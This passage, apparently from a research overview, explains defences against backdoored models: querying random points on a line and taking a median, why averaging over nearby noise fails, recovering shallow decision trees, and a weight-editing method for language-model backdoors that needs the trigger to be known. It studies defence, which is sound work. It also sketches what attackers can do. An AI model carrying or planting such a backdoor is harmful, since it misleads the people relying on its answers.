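One method applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Because the attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at a particular input, the defender instead queries two other points on a straight line through that input, chosen so that each point is random on its own. If the points are 2 and 3 units away in the same direction and the model answers 5 and 6, the answer rises by 1 per unit, so the answer at the original input should be 3. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes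 the median of the estimates, so a few corrupted answers make no difference.

The possible error grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, but the number of queries doesn't grow. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the growth in error when the noise in the true labels is harmless, and extend the method to polynomials. For yes/no inputs, they have a method that produces a complete clean model if a few simple patterns largely determine the correct answer, as in a shallow decision tree. The method queries the supplied model to find which patterns matter, then measures their influence again using fresh labelled data.

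A simpler defence is to average the model's answers over random points close to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) warn that this fails if the attacker can change inputs by more than the added noise. An attacker can also corrupt the answers everywhere near a chosen input. Querying points from the whole domain avoids this problem, because the model must be right on most of them to pass an ordinary accuracy test.

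The guarantees depend on the structure of the task, which the attacker doesn't control. The methods may fail if the true labels don't have the assumed structure, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions has a suitable structure. For language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor by editing the weights, but the defender must already know the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into the text.
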